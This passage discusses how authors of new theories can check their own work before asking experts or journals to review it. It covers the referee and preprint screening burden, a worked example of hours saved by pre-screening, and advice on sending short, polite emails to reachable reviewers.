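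That approach may get an author an answer, but it moves the work to journals and their referees. If many people do the same, editors will have to reject more papers without a full review, including some good ones. Preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, face a similar choice between screening more strictly and letting readers do the sorting. Referees also reject papers for reasons other than errors. Another commenter, who reviews conference papers, often sees correct but uninteresting results, and the review form has a box for this.

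The earlier example shows how much time authors could save reviewers by testing their own theories first. Experts who spent an hour on each of the 10,000 theories would need 10,000 hours to find the 100 good ones. If authors submitted only theories that had passed the stricter check, experts would need about 100 hours and would find 90 of the good ones. The other ten would fail the check and never reach the experts, so an author whose theory fails should look for the reason before deciding whether to abandon it.

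One commenter on eggsyntax's post suggested that authors send a short, polite email that shows one or two results and asks what to do next, instead of asking someone to judge a whole theory. Authors could start with someone who has some training and is easier to reach than a leading expert, as Price did when he sent his proof to Barreto.
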